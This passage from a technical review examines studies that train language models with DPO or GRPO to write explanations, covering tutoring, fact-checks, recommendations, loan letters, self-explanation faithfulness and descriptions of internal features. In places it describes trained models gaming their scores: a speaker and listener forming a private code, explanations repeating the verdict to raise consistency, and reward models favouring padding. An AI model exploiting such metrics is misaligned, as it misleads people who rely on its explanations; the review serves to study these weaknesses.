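One question gave the ratio of Erica's marbles to Rebecca's as 1/4 to 6/8, and a student answered that Erica had twice as many. According to the teacher, the student had noticed only that the denominator doubled. The SFT model's message suggested that the student had simplified a fraction incorrectly. After DPO on ranked messages, the model's message was more specific but wrong, suggesting that the student had simplified 6/8 to 1/2. After DPO on both ranked messages and mismatches, the message suggested that the student had divided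 8 by 4, which fits the teacher's diagnosis. For every model tested, most of the remaining failures were messages that didn't identify how the student had reached the wrong answer.

SFT had the highest overlap scores of the trained models because it copied the teachers' style most closely. To compare the automatic scores with human judgement, two people labelled 80 messages. GPT-4's rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with their labels, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore each reached 0.40. The 0.40 overstates how well these two metrics match human judgement, because the sample included teachers' messages, which automatically get perfect overlap scores.

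The human labels were not very consistent either. Kappa between the two labellers was 0.53 for correctness and diagnosis, but only 0.29 for positive tone. By their labels, about one in five of the messages that GPT-4 judged correct were wrong. In one example, a shop takes 20 per cent off a jacket and then a further 10 per cent off the reduced price, and a student gives the total reduction as 8 per cent. GPT-4 accepted the explanation that the student had added the two discounts, although adding them gives 30 per cent.

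GPT-4 labelled the ranked training pairs and also graded the final test, so the test could miss the same errors that GPT-4 missed when labelling. The labels on the mismatched pairs don't depend on GPT-4, but only GPT-4 measured the improvement those pairs brought. No student read any of the messages.

### Tutoring dialogues and a simulated student

The same group later tried to train for the effect on the student. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used conversations about school maths problems in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. For each tutor turn they collected the human tutor's reply and replies from GPT-4o and two Llama models. They scored every reply by

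$$s = \lambda\, p + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

where *p* is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct, *r* is GPT-4o's rubric rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance, normally 0.5. Two replies became a preference pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

The prediction came from a language model trained on such dialogues. The model gave a tutor turn that led to a correct reply a higher probability than one that led to a wrong reply about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on GPT-4o's replies and then with DPO on 9,662 pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy with SFT on the human tutors' replies.

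| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Rubric rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, prompting only | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama, SFT on human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o, then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Copying the human tutors lowered the rubric rating because many of their replies were short and just told the student to try again. DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct student answer well above every other tutor's, mostly because the trained model asked easier and more concrete questions.

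In one dialogue, a trader buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars for half a dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total profit, which gave the student a predicted 0.59 chance of answering correctly. The DPO model asked what 50 divided by 2 is, which raised the predicted chance to 0.84. GPT-4o rated both replies 10 out of 10, so with the prediction and the rating weighted equally (λ = 0.5), the replies would score 0.795 and 0.92. In training data, this difference would be enough to make the easier question the chosen output.

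Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the model's questions asked for more than simple arithmetic. But a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit, so a higher chance of a correct next reply doesn't necessarily mean more learning. A better measure would be whether the student can later solve a similar problem alone. The same predictor also helped label the training pairs and scored the test, much as GPT-4 had in the earlier study.

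Two university students compared replies at 50 points in 10 dialogues without knowing who or what had written each reply. On average, they ranked the DPO model's replies as the most likely to produce a correct answer and gave them a rubric rating of 8.55, against 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for human tutors. These leads were statistically significant, but the two raters' rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06), and consecutive turns from one dialogue are not independent. As in the earlier study, no real learners took part.

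### When quality and origin go together

If all the chosen texts come from one source and all the rejected ones from another, a model may learn only the first source's typical length or stock phrases. Three more recent projects built their pairs in different ways:

| Explanation | Source of the chosen text | Source of the rejected text | What decided the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi fact-checks | Professional fact-checkers, partly rewritten by a model | Three language models | The source |
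| Film recommendations | Language models | Language models | Prompted judge models |
| Descriptions of birds | The model in training | The model in training | Agreement with annotations, and a simulated listener |

### Hindi fact-checks

In *From Fragments to Facts*, Bansal, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether a Hindi news story is true and to explain the verdict. They took 5,000 true and 5,000 false stories from fact-checking websites. The prompt was the first paragraph, which reports the story without judging it. The chosen output was the website's explanation, and the rejected outputs were explanations that GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote from that paragraph alone.

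The fact-checkers had better evidence than the models. One story concerned a viral video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, which someone had cropped to remove his correction of a misstatement. A fact-checker who has found the full recording can explain this, but a model can't infer it from the opening paragraph alone. Many chosen explanations probably contain facts missing from their prompts, so training a model to make those explanations more likely may teach it to invent evidence in the style of a fact-checker.

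The wording also differed obviously. Websites often report true stories without saying that they are true, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite these explanations to include at least two explicit statements that the news was true. The rewriting affected half of all chosen texts. The chosen texts were also longer, averaging 125 tokens compared with 98 to 112 for the three models' texts.

The trained models nevertheless learned more than style. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict on 72.9 per cent of stories after SFT and 76.4 per cent after DPO, and Gemma 2 9B improved from 74.1 to 77.8 per cent. Repeating a stock phrase would not have improved their accuracy. The chosen explanations always contained the right verdict, but the models' own explanations sometimes did not, so the pairs also provided information about which stories were false.

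It is less clear whether the reasons improved. Three students compared 800 explanations with the fact-checkers' originals and rated them from 0 to 5. Llama's average rose from 3.07 after SFT to 3.87 after DPO. But each rating averages factual accuracy, reasoning, completeness and expression, so better writing could account for much of the increase.

The researchers' own version of DPO did better still, with a rating of 4.23 and 81.2 per cent of verdicts right for Llama. It replaces the DPO margin with

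$$\frac{\beta}{v+\epsilon}\left[(1+a^{+})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \max(0.01,\,a^{-})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the shares of important statements in the chosen and rejected texts that GPT-4o mini labels as true. The number *v* measures how much the model's token probabilities vary across five answers to the same prompt, and ε is a learned constant.

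The weight on the rejected text seems to work against the aim of improving accuracy. The weight is 1 if all the text's statements are true and 0.01 if they are all false, so at the same margin, training pushes an accurate rejected explanation down 100 times as hard as a completely false one. The measure of variation probably has little effect. It averages over the whole vocabulary, so it can't exceed one divided by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which is less than 0.00001 for Llama 3.1.

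The improvement may have other causes. The formula gives the chosen text more weight than the rejected text, as DPO-Shift does, which may limit likelihood displacement. Bansal and colleagues also ordered the training pairs from easy to hard, which improved the scores in a separate test. When they checked GPT-4o mini's accuracy as a fact-checker, it accepted 55 of the 170 claims that people had labelled false.

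A cleaner test would use a mismatch like the one in the mathematics study, with the fact-check of a different story as the rejected text. If both texts came from the same websites and were rewritten in the same way, style would no longer distinguish the chosen text from the rejected one. The prompt should also include the evidence the fact-checkers used.

### Film recommendations with separate judges

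A film website can explain a recommendation by listing the films in a user's history that led to it. Programs identify the films whose removal from the history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. On a standard dataset, the lists averaged between 10 and 21 films, depending on the method, which is too many for most users to make sense of. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) used language models to summarise the lists in phrases such as "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s".

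The researchers gave the models the genres and years, but not the titles, of up to 20 films from the list and 20 others from the user's history. They scored each phrase for correctness, informativeness and linguistic quality. Correctness is the average match between the phrase and films on the list. Informativeness is correctness minus the average match with the user's other films, so if someone watches only dramas, "drama films" is correct but uninformative.

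During training, prompted judge models scored phrases from two language models, and the scores determined the preference pairs. For the final test, the researchers replaced these judges with small classifiers trained on human labels, which agreed with people on 91 and 92 per cent of held-out examples. This is a better design than using GPT-4 for both training and testing. But the test was not fully independent, because the researchers had also used the classifiers, with other users' data, to help select the final DPO model.

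The researchers tested three language models with seven methods of finding the films. Averaged over the 21 combinations, DPO raised correctness from 0.36 to 0.43, but informativeness only from 0.13 to 0.15. The average match with the user's other films must therefore have risen from 0.23 to 0.27. About two-thirds of the gain in correctness came from phrases that better described the user's whole history, including films that had not led to the recommendation.

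Ministral 8B with a method called LIME-RS is an extreme case. Correctness rose from 0.32 to 0.52 and informativeness from 0.11 to 0.13, but linguistic quality fell from 0.86 to 0.59. The model had mostly learned to write broader descriptions. Language models wrote both texts in each pair, so this shortcut came from the scoring rather than from a difference between human and machine writing.

Linguistic quality fell in 13 of the 21 combinations, though the training judges' scores might not have shown this decline. One phrase from a trained model, "drama films from 1960s to 1990s", got 0.89 for linguistic quality from the training judge and 0 from the classifier. Cahlik and colleagues did not ask users whether the phrases helped them understand a recommendation or choose a film.

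Explanations can also help a recommender without customers reading them. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes a model trained with SFT and DPO to explain why viewers like or dislike a live-streamer. It learned from 187,532 questionnaire answers, and its output feeds the program that ranks streams. In trials with real users, adding reasons for liking a streamer increased watch time by 0.99 per cent, and adding reasons for disliking one cut "hate" feedback by 8.16 per cent. These trials compared ranking with and without the reasons, so they don't isolate DPO's contribution.

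### Descriptions adapted to a listener

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, judged explanations by whether a listener could use them. They started with a model that identifies birds in photographs. A second model, the speaker, described each photograph in up to six claims from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly" or "black wing", each marked true or false. A third model, the listener, had to infer from these claims alone which species the first model had named.

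In each round of training, the speaker generated four descriptions of every photograph. The researchers ranked them by how well their claims matched existing annotations and how likely the listener was to name the right species. They then trained the speaker with DPO on the six preference pairs from each photograph. After retraining the listener on new descriptions, they repeated the process with the latest speaker as the reference model.

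Listeners named the right species out of 200 possibilities 53 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the speaker had learned only to make true claims. On photographs of everyday objects, the figure rose from 34 to 67 per cent. Both texts in each pair came from the same speaker, so the model could not succeed by copying the style of a better source.

But a speaker and listener that train together can develop a private code. If the speaker always uses the same six claims for goldfinches, the listener can learn that those claims mean "goldfinch", even when some don't fit the bird in the picture. Two results suggest this happened. The speaker's descriptions of birds of the same species were more alike than the human annotations were, and its claims about chest X-rays were less accurate than those of a speaker trained only for truth.

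People who have not learned the code provide a better test. Teneggi and colleagues gave 40 participants descriptions without the photographs and had them choose among five species. They compared several speakers, including one trained to avoid claims about the bill, tail and shape because they thought people might find those features hard to use. Overall, participants did better with descriptions from the speakers trained with a listener, especially the one that avoided those features.

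Simulated listeners can differ greatly from people in how well they recognise a single species. The model listener always recognised the American goldfinch, but people did so only 52 per cent of the time from the same speaker's descriptions. When the descriptions left out the bill, tail and shape, they had room to mention the black wing and forehead, and people's accuracy rose to 79 per cent. For Wilson's warbler, the same restriction lowered people's accuracy from 60 to 36 per cent, because the bill had helped them to identify it. Each figure comes from only about 32 answers, so sampling error is up to 17 points either way. The researchers had also picked species that the model listeners recognised well, so people would probably do worse on other birds.

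This user study is stronger evidence of usefulness than a rating, because participants had to act on the explanations. It doesn't show that the bird program relied on the features in the description. The fixed list of claims also made it easy to check whether the descriptions were true, whereas a model that writes free text could make claims that nobody has annotated.

The researchers never used the participants' answers for training. They took their preference pairs from model listeners and guessed which features people would find difficult. Collecting preferences from the intended readers might have shown that the bill was useful for one bird but distracting for another.

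### Loan decisions explained without preference pairs

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, chose reinforcement learning to avoid collecting human judgements of explanations for training. They trained Qwen3-4B to approve or deny American mortgage applications and explain its decisions to loan officers and applicants.

After SFT on 30,000 examples written by GPT-5, the model was trained with GRPO in two stages. In the first, it wrote its reasoning, an explanation and then a decision, and earned a reward if the decision matched the lender's. The reward applied to everything the model wrote, so it favoured explanations that led to correct decisions. In the second stage, the parameters added for the first were frozen and new ones were trained to improve the tone of messages to applicants. A program gave one point for a reading level at or below eighth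 grade and up to one point for politeness.

The politeness reward is four times the share of a message's tokens that belong to polite expressions, such as "thank you" and "please", capped at 1. The reward therefore keeps rising until such expressions make up a quarter of the message, far more than most applicants would want. This stage used only 1,000 applications, which may have limited the effect. The reading formula, like the one in the study of answers for carers, cannot detect a false reason.

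The trained model made the right decision in 84.5 per cent of cases when writing for loan officers and 82.5 per cent when writing for applicants. The original Qwen model was right in about 63 per cent. Lenders had approved about three-quarters of the applications in the data, so if the test had the same mix, approving every application would have been right about 75 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues recruited 110 consumers to compare messages and excluded two for answering too quickly, which left 536 comparisons. In each comparison, consumers saw an application with one message from the original Qwen model and one from the trained model, in random order. They preferred the trained model's messages and rated them higher on qualities such as clarity, fairness, trustworthiness and practical advice. Three experienced loan professionals made another 30 comparisons of the explanations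 for loan officers, and they also preferred the trained model.

The human ratings are better evidence of what customers like than a judge model's scores, and they were not used in training. But the original Qwen model made many more wrong decisions, so some of the trained model's messages may have seemed fairer or more reasonable because the decision was right. Comparing only applications that both models decided correctly would remove this effect. The human test also left out the SFT model, so imitating GPT-5 may account for much of the improvement.

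Reinforcement learning suited this task because the data recorded each lender's decision and a program could score the tone. Rewards based on the decision and tone don't measure whether an applicant understands the refusal or knows what to change before applying again. To train for that with DPO, developers could test applicants on both points and mark as chosen whichever of two explanations helped them answer correctly.

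## Explanations of a model's own decisions and internal features

When a model refuses a mortgage application, the applicant can judge whether the refusal letter is clear and polite, but not whether its reasons are the ones that led to the refusal. In the study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, people's plausibility ratings barely correlated with how well the explanations predicted the model's other answers. Training a model with DPO on such ratings would mainly make its explanations of its own decisions more convincing.

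*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to bring explanations closer to what had influenced the model's answers. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and their ratings averaged 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The students found nearly every explanation plausible, so their ratings could not have identified the ones closest to the model's reasons.

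Researchers who work on explanations of a model's own decisions and internal features label preference pairs without human annotators. They sample several explanations, score each one by running the model, and mark a high-scoring explanation as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The DPO loss stays the same.

### Explanations that fit only one answer

GPT-4 can justify opposite verdicts with the same evidence. In one example, it cited the amount of positive language in a hotel review to explain both why the review was genuine and why it was fake. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, argue that such explanations can't be faithful, because a faithful explanation has to support the model's answer over the opposite one. A program can check this condition without information about how the model decided, but an explanation that meets it may still be unfaithful.

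Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency, compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the explanation:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{p(a \mid x, e)}{p(\neg a \mid x, e)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(\neg a \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the question together with the review, *a* is the model's answer, ¬*a* is the opposite answer and *e* is the explanation. The score is the change in the log-odds of the answer after the model reads the explanation. If an explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.7 to 0.9, the odds rise from 2.33 to 9 and the log-odds from 0.85 to 2.20, so the score is 1.35. A negative score means the explanation lowered the probability of the model's answer. Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as consistent if it scores above 2, meaning it multiplies the odds by more than 7.4.

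By Bayes' rule, the score also measures how much more likely the model is to write this explanation for its own answer than for the opposite one. An explanation such as "It uses a lot of positive language" would score near zero, because the model would be about as likely to write it for either answer. The researchers calculate the score from answer probabilities because the probability of a whole explanation is harder to estimate reliably and depends on its length.

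They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Yi 1.5 9B on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon. They first fine-tuned the models to classify reviews, since the original Llama and Mistral models did little better than guessing. When the fine-tuned models explained their classifications, between 62 and 86 per cent of the explanations had negative scores, depending on the model.

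These figures may exaggerate the problem. A fine-tuned classifier can assign a very high probability to its answer, and any extra text in the prompt may lower it. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is −2.4, although the same answer is still by far the most likely. The scores are probably better for ranking explanations of the same review than for counting unfaithful ones.

DPO needs only a ranking of the explanations. For each review, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations of the model's verdict, half of them at a higher temperature for variety. For hotel reviews, they drew chosen explanations from the top 10 per cent and rejected ones from the bottom 10 per cent, and kept a pair only if the chosen explanation scored above zero and the rejected one below. For product reviews, they used the top and bottom 5 per cent and dropped the requirement that the scores fall on opposite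 sides of zero, because many explanations of "fake" verdicts scored low.

To test faithfulness separately, they trained a student model to imitate the classifier from 10 or 20 examples, each with the classifier's prediction and an explanation. The student then classified new reviews without explanations. If the explanations reveal how the classifier decides, the student should match its predictions more often. The table gives the student's F1 score out of 100.

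| Model and reviews | Consistency, SFT | Consistency, DPO | Student F1, SFT explanations | Student F1, DPO explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi 1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi 1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

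Zhao and Daumé report that consistency improved by 43 to 292 per cent and faithfulness by 1.5 to 9.7 per cent, but these ranges are on different scales. The faithfulness figures are gains in F1 points, while the consistency figures divide each gain by the size of the starting score, which can be close to zero. Yi's 292 per cent on hotel reviews is a gain of 3.8 points from a start of 1.3, while Llama's larger gain of 6.6 points is only 169 per cent. Three of the six average consistency scores were still negative after DPO, partly because Mistral had few good explanations to learn from. On hotel reviews, even its best sampled explanations averaged −2.1.

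Still, more consistent explanations were not reliably more faithful. The student's largest gain, 9.7 points, came where consistency rose least. An explanation can support an answer without describing how the model reached it, and the easiest way to support an answer is to repeat it. In one published comparison, the SFT explanation scores −2.7 and the DPO explanation scores 2.0. The DPO explanation opens with "The review is truthful for the following reasons", whereas the SFT explanation never states the verdict outright. A model that reads this opening will favour "truthful" whatever reasons follow. The student gains nothing from the repetition because its examples already contain the verdict. Developers who copy the method should delete any statement of the verdict before scoring.

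The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Rank correlations between three versions of the prompt imply that any two versions order between 64 and 78 per cent of explanation pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Using only the top and bottom of each ranking should reduce this noise, but some pairs are probably still mislabelled.

### Explanations that rely on the same words

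A consistent explanation may still rely on different parts of the question than the answer does. Admoni and colleagues use attribution methods to look for this mismatch. These methods score each input word by how much it contributed to the output. LIME blanks out random words in 500 versions of the question, records how the output's log-probability changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) moves from a blank input to the real one in 25 steps and adds up the gradients along the way.

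The researchers compute these numbers once for the model's answer and once for its explanation, then rank the words by importance in each case. Spearman's correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *m* is the number of words and *d*ᵢ is the difference between word *i*'s two ranks. Suppose the answer depends on "wind", "sails", "boat" and "sea", in that order. If the explanation depends on the same words but with the first two swapped, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the order is completely reversed, it is −1.

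Real correlations are much lower. On one question about sailing, Llama 3.2 3B chose the answer "windy", and the words "sails" and "windy" influenced that choice most. Its best explanation, which described wind filling the sails, scored 0.25, while its worst, which focused on calm seas, scored 0.08.

Admoni and colleagues collected more than 85,000 decisions by two Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with about five explanations of each decision (428,000 in total). For training, they paired the explanations of each decision that had the highest and lowest Spearman correlations. They also considered cosine similarity, which compares the sizes of the numbers instead of their order, but it barely separated good explanations from bad ones. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average best and worst cosine scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.087 and 0.077, compared with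 0.318 and 0.051 for Spearman's correlation.

The gains were modest. These are average correlations under LIME for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA:

| Explanations from | Original model answers | Trained model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.182 | – |
| Model after SFT on the chosen explanations | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| Model after DPO | 0.202 | 0.206 |

On held-out questions from the datasets used for training, DPO changed the accuracy of the Llama models' answers by at most 1.5 per cent. Picking the best of the original model's five explanations would have given a score of 0.313, a much larger improvement than training gave. This would require about 3,000 runs of the model per question, since LIME needs 500 for the answer and 500 for each explanation. Training makes sense mainly when running the model that many times is impractical.

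SFT made the explanations worse, and Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs the contrast with rejected explanations. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate that contrast. The chosen explanations were the model's own best samples, so copying them should not have pushed the average so far below its starting point. DPO used a beta of about 5, which keeps the policy very close to the reference model. SFT ran for the same ten passes without that constraint, so overtraining may have caused some of the decline. SFT with fewer passes, or with a penalty for drift, would be a fairer baseline.

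Models trained on ECQA or on easy science questions also improved on two other datasets, by 10 to 14 per cent, when the trained model both answered and explained. But Llama 3.1 8B's answers there became less accurate, by up to 3.6 points. Results were mixed when the trained model explained the original model's answers, and in some cases the correlation fell. This matters to a developer who wants to explain a model already in use without changing its decisions.

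The improvement did not carry over to another attribution method. A model trained on pairs ranked by LIG scored 0.177 under LIME on ECQA both before and after training. Admoni and colleagues report that LIME and LIG ranked the same explanation first about 20 per cent of the time and had about 60 per cent overlap in their top three. Random orderings of five explanations would produce the same percentages, so these figures suggest hardly any agreement between the methods. Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement on which explanations are best as moderate, and say that the methods capture different notions of importance.

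LIME and LIG may therefore label the same pair differently, and nobody knows which method is closer to what drove the answer. Admoni and colleagues respond that the model can't merely have exploited the method's quirks, because cosine similarity also improved even though training did not target it. But both similarity measures are calculated from the same attribution scores, so any errors in those scores would affect both. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping only pairs on which several attribution methods agree, though this would discard many pairs.

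The method also had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, the only model from another family. The worst explanation's average correlation rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

### Descriptions of features inside a model

Researchers also want to explain what a model represents internally. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. In symbols,

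$$x \approx b + \sum_{i} f_i v_i$$

where *x* is the list of activations, *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active at this token, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the error in rebuilding *x* plus a penalty on the total size of the *f*ᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

The autoencoder finds features but does not describe them. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts descriptions that language models wrote after reading the texts that activated each feature most. Some of these descriptions are plausible but wrong. For example, GPT-5 described one Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a test sentence written to fit this description did not activate it. The feature actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

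He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train a model to write better descriptions, using the feature's activation as the judge. Their explainer is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study. It receives no example texts. Instead, the researchers add the feature's direction *v*ᵢ to the explainer's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, rescaled to match their size. The training has four steps:

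1. Fine-tune the explainer on Neuronpedia's standard descriptions, which GPT-4o mini wrote, for 10,000 to 40,000 features.
2. For each of several thousand new features, sample six descriptions from the explainer. Have another language model write four short texts that fit each description.
3. Run the original model on the texts. A description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
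4. Build preference pairs from the scores and train the explainer with DPO.

The description with the highest score becomes the chosen output, and the best description that scores at least 15 per cent lower becomes the rejected one. If six descriptions score 20, 18, 16, 9, 3 and 0, the cut-off is 17, so the description scoring 20 is paired with the one scoring 16 rather than the one scoring 0. This close pairing is meant to teach the explainer fine distinctions, such as preferring "HTML superscript tags" to "HTML tags", instead of distinctions it can already make. The researchers drop a feature if even its best description produces little activation, or if all six score about the same.

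A preference label is more likely to be wrong when the rejected description scores almost as high as the chosen one. Each score depends on the best of only four texts, so a gap between 20 and 16 could come from a single sentence that happened to score well. Using more texts per description would make these labels more reliable. The paper describes its rejected descriptions as plausible ones that fail to activate the feature, but under this rule many of them activate it strongly.

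After the first round of DPO, the explainer writes new descriptions for the same features, and the researchers score them again. A second round then trains on the new preference pairs, with the first-round model as the reference. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, both rounds improved the descriptions. One feature's description changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to one about shipbuilding and naval history, then to one about commissioning and cancelling Royal Navy ships. The share of test sentences that activated the feature rose from 0 to 80 and then 100 per cent.

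A language model writes ten new sentences from each description of a feature. The paper's main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of these sentences that produce at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation. The table gives averages over 300 features that the explainer had not seen in training.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
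| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

SAEExplainer outperformed GPT-4o mini, whose descriptions it had first learned to copy, by 24 to 27 points on the two smaller models and by 10 to 16 points on Gemma 2 27B. This is good evidence that training on measured activations can make a model better than the examples it first learned from. Its lead over Claude and GPT-5 is smaller and harder to interpret, because generative accuracy closely resembles the score used to train SAEExplainer, although the researchers used different prompts for the two measures. Claude and GPT-5 also wrote their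 descriptions without any feedback from the model under study. A fairer comparison would have them write six descriptions each and keep the one with the highest activation.

Two other tests are more independent of the training. In one, the researchers artificially strengthen a feature while the model writes, and a judge model uses the feature's description to try to pick the resulting texts out of three sets. SAEExplainer led in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the middle layer of Gemma 2 27B, it scored 38 per cent, compared with 40 for GPT-5's descriptions and 33 for guessing.

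In the other test, three people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They were right on 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31 with Neuronpedia's standard ones. SAEExplainer's descriptions did clearly better than the standard ones, but their three-feature lead over Claude's could easily be chance.

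Rewarding high activation can also make descriptions too narrow. When the researchers sampled ten descriptions per feature instead of six, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at identifying how the feature affects the model's writing. A description that names one word that strongly activates the feature earns a high score even if the feature also responds to other things. Scoring descriptions on a varied set of real texts that activate the feature would penalise such omissions.

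Even an accurate description of a feature may not explain a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 look up the most active features at chosen points in a conversation, with Neuronpedia's descriptions, before it predicted how edits to the prompt would change the behaviour of the model under study. Neither these descriptions nor two other tools that put activations into words improved its predictions. The two tools' output usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question, but one tool's output explicitly stated a causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. Better descriptions of single features, such as SAEExplainer's, would not by themselves supply this link.

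### What a reward model rewards

The same approach can explain the scores of a reward model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show an explainer model two answers to one prompt and ask it to name behaviours that made one score higher, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. To test each suggestion, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward, the suggestion goes into the chosen output. The rejected output contains an equal number of suggestions that failed at least one test.

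Across three reward models and three explainers, the share of suggestions that passed both tests rose from 25–40 per cent after SFT to 38–48 per cent after DPO. GPT-4o, which had written the SFT examples, scored 35–38 per cent.

Successful explanations can help anyone who builds preference pairs with a reward model. In one reward model, RewardExplainer found six suspicious preferences, including padding, polished language and restating the user's situation. The researchers then retrained the model on pairs whose rejected answers had these traits added. Its score on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations.

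### When training changes the model being explained

Training can change a model's reasons for its decisions, so a preference pair about those reasons can go out of date. Suppose a model tends to follow a user's hint, so the chosen explanation mentions the hint. If training then leads the model to ignore hints, that explanation is no longer true. A pair about why ice floats doesn't have this problem, because training can't change the answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds that developers can't compute preference pairs once and reuse them across models or training steps, so they use online reinforcement learning with GRPO instead.

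To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An explanation receives a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get the reward only half the time.

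The researchers measure success by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer. If the explanations mention 41 of those 50 and 9 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.64. The original models scored near zero. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.536 and Qwen3 8B reached 0.404. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607.

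The paper gives identical figures for hints in another experiment, in which SFT taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. At least one set may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on. The models trained with SFT rarely mentioned influential insertions in their explanations, but they had been trained only on the yes-or-no question. Cheah and colleagues did not train a model with DPO for comparison.

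Models trained with reinforcement learning also did well on new question sets with the same kind of insertion, but not on questions with a different kind. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Leaving things out is an easy way to avoid false mentions, but it also gives the reader less to check.

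The experiment does not fully follow the researchers' own argument. They used the initial model to label which insertions changed the answer, and kept those labels throughout training. They acknowledge that the labels may have become outdated, and that part of the measured gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. The model wrote new explanations at every step, but DPO pairs built at the start would have relied on the same labels.

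The case against fixed pairs is also narrower than it first appears. It applies only if training changes the model whose behaviour supplies the labels, and most of the projects above avoid this:

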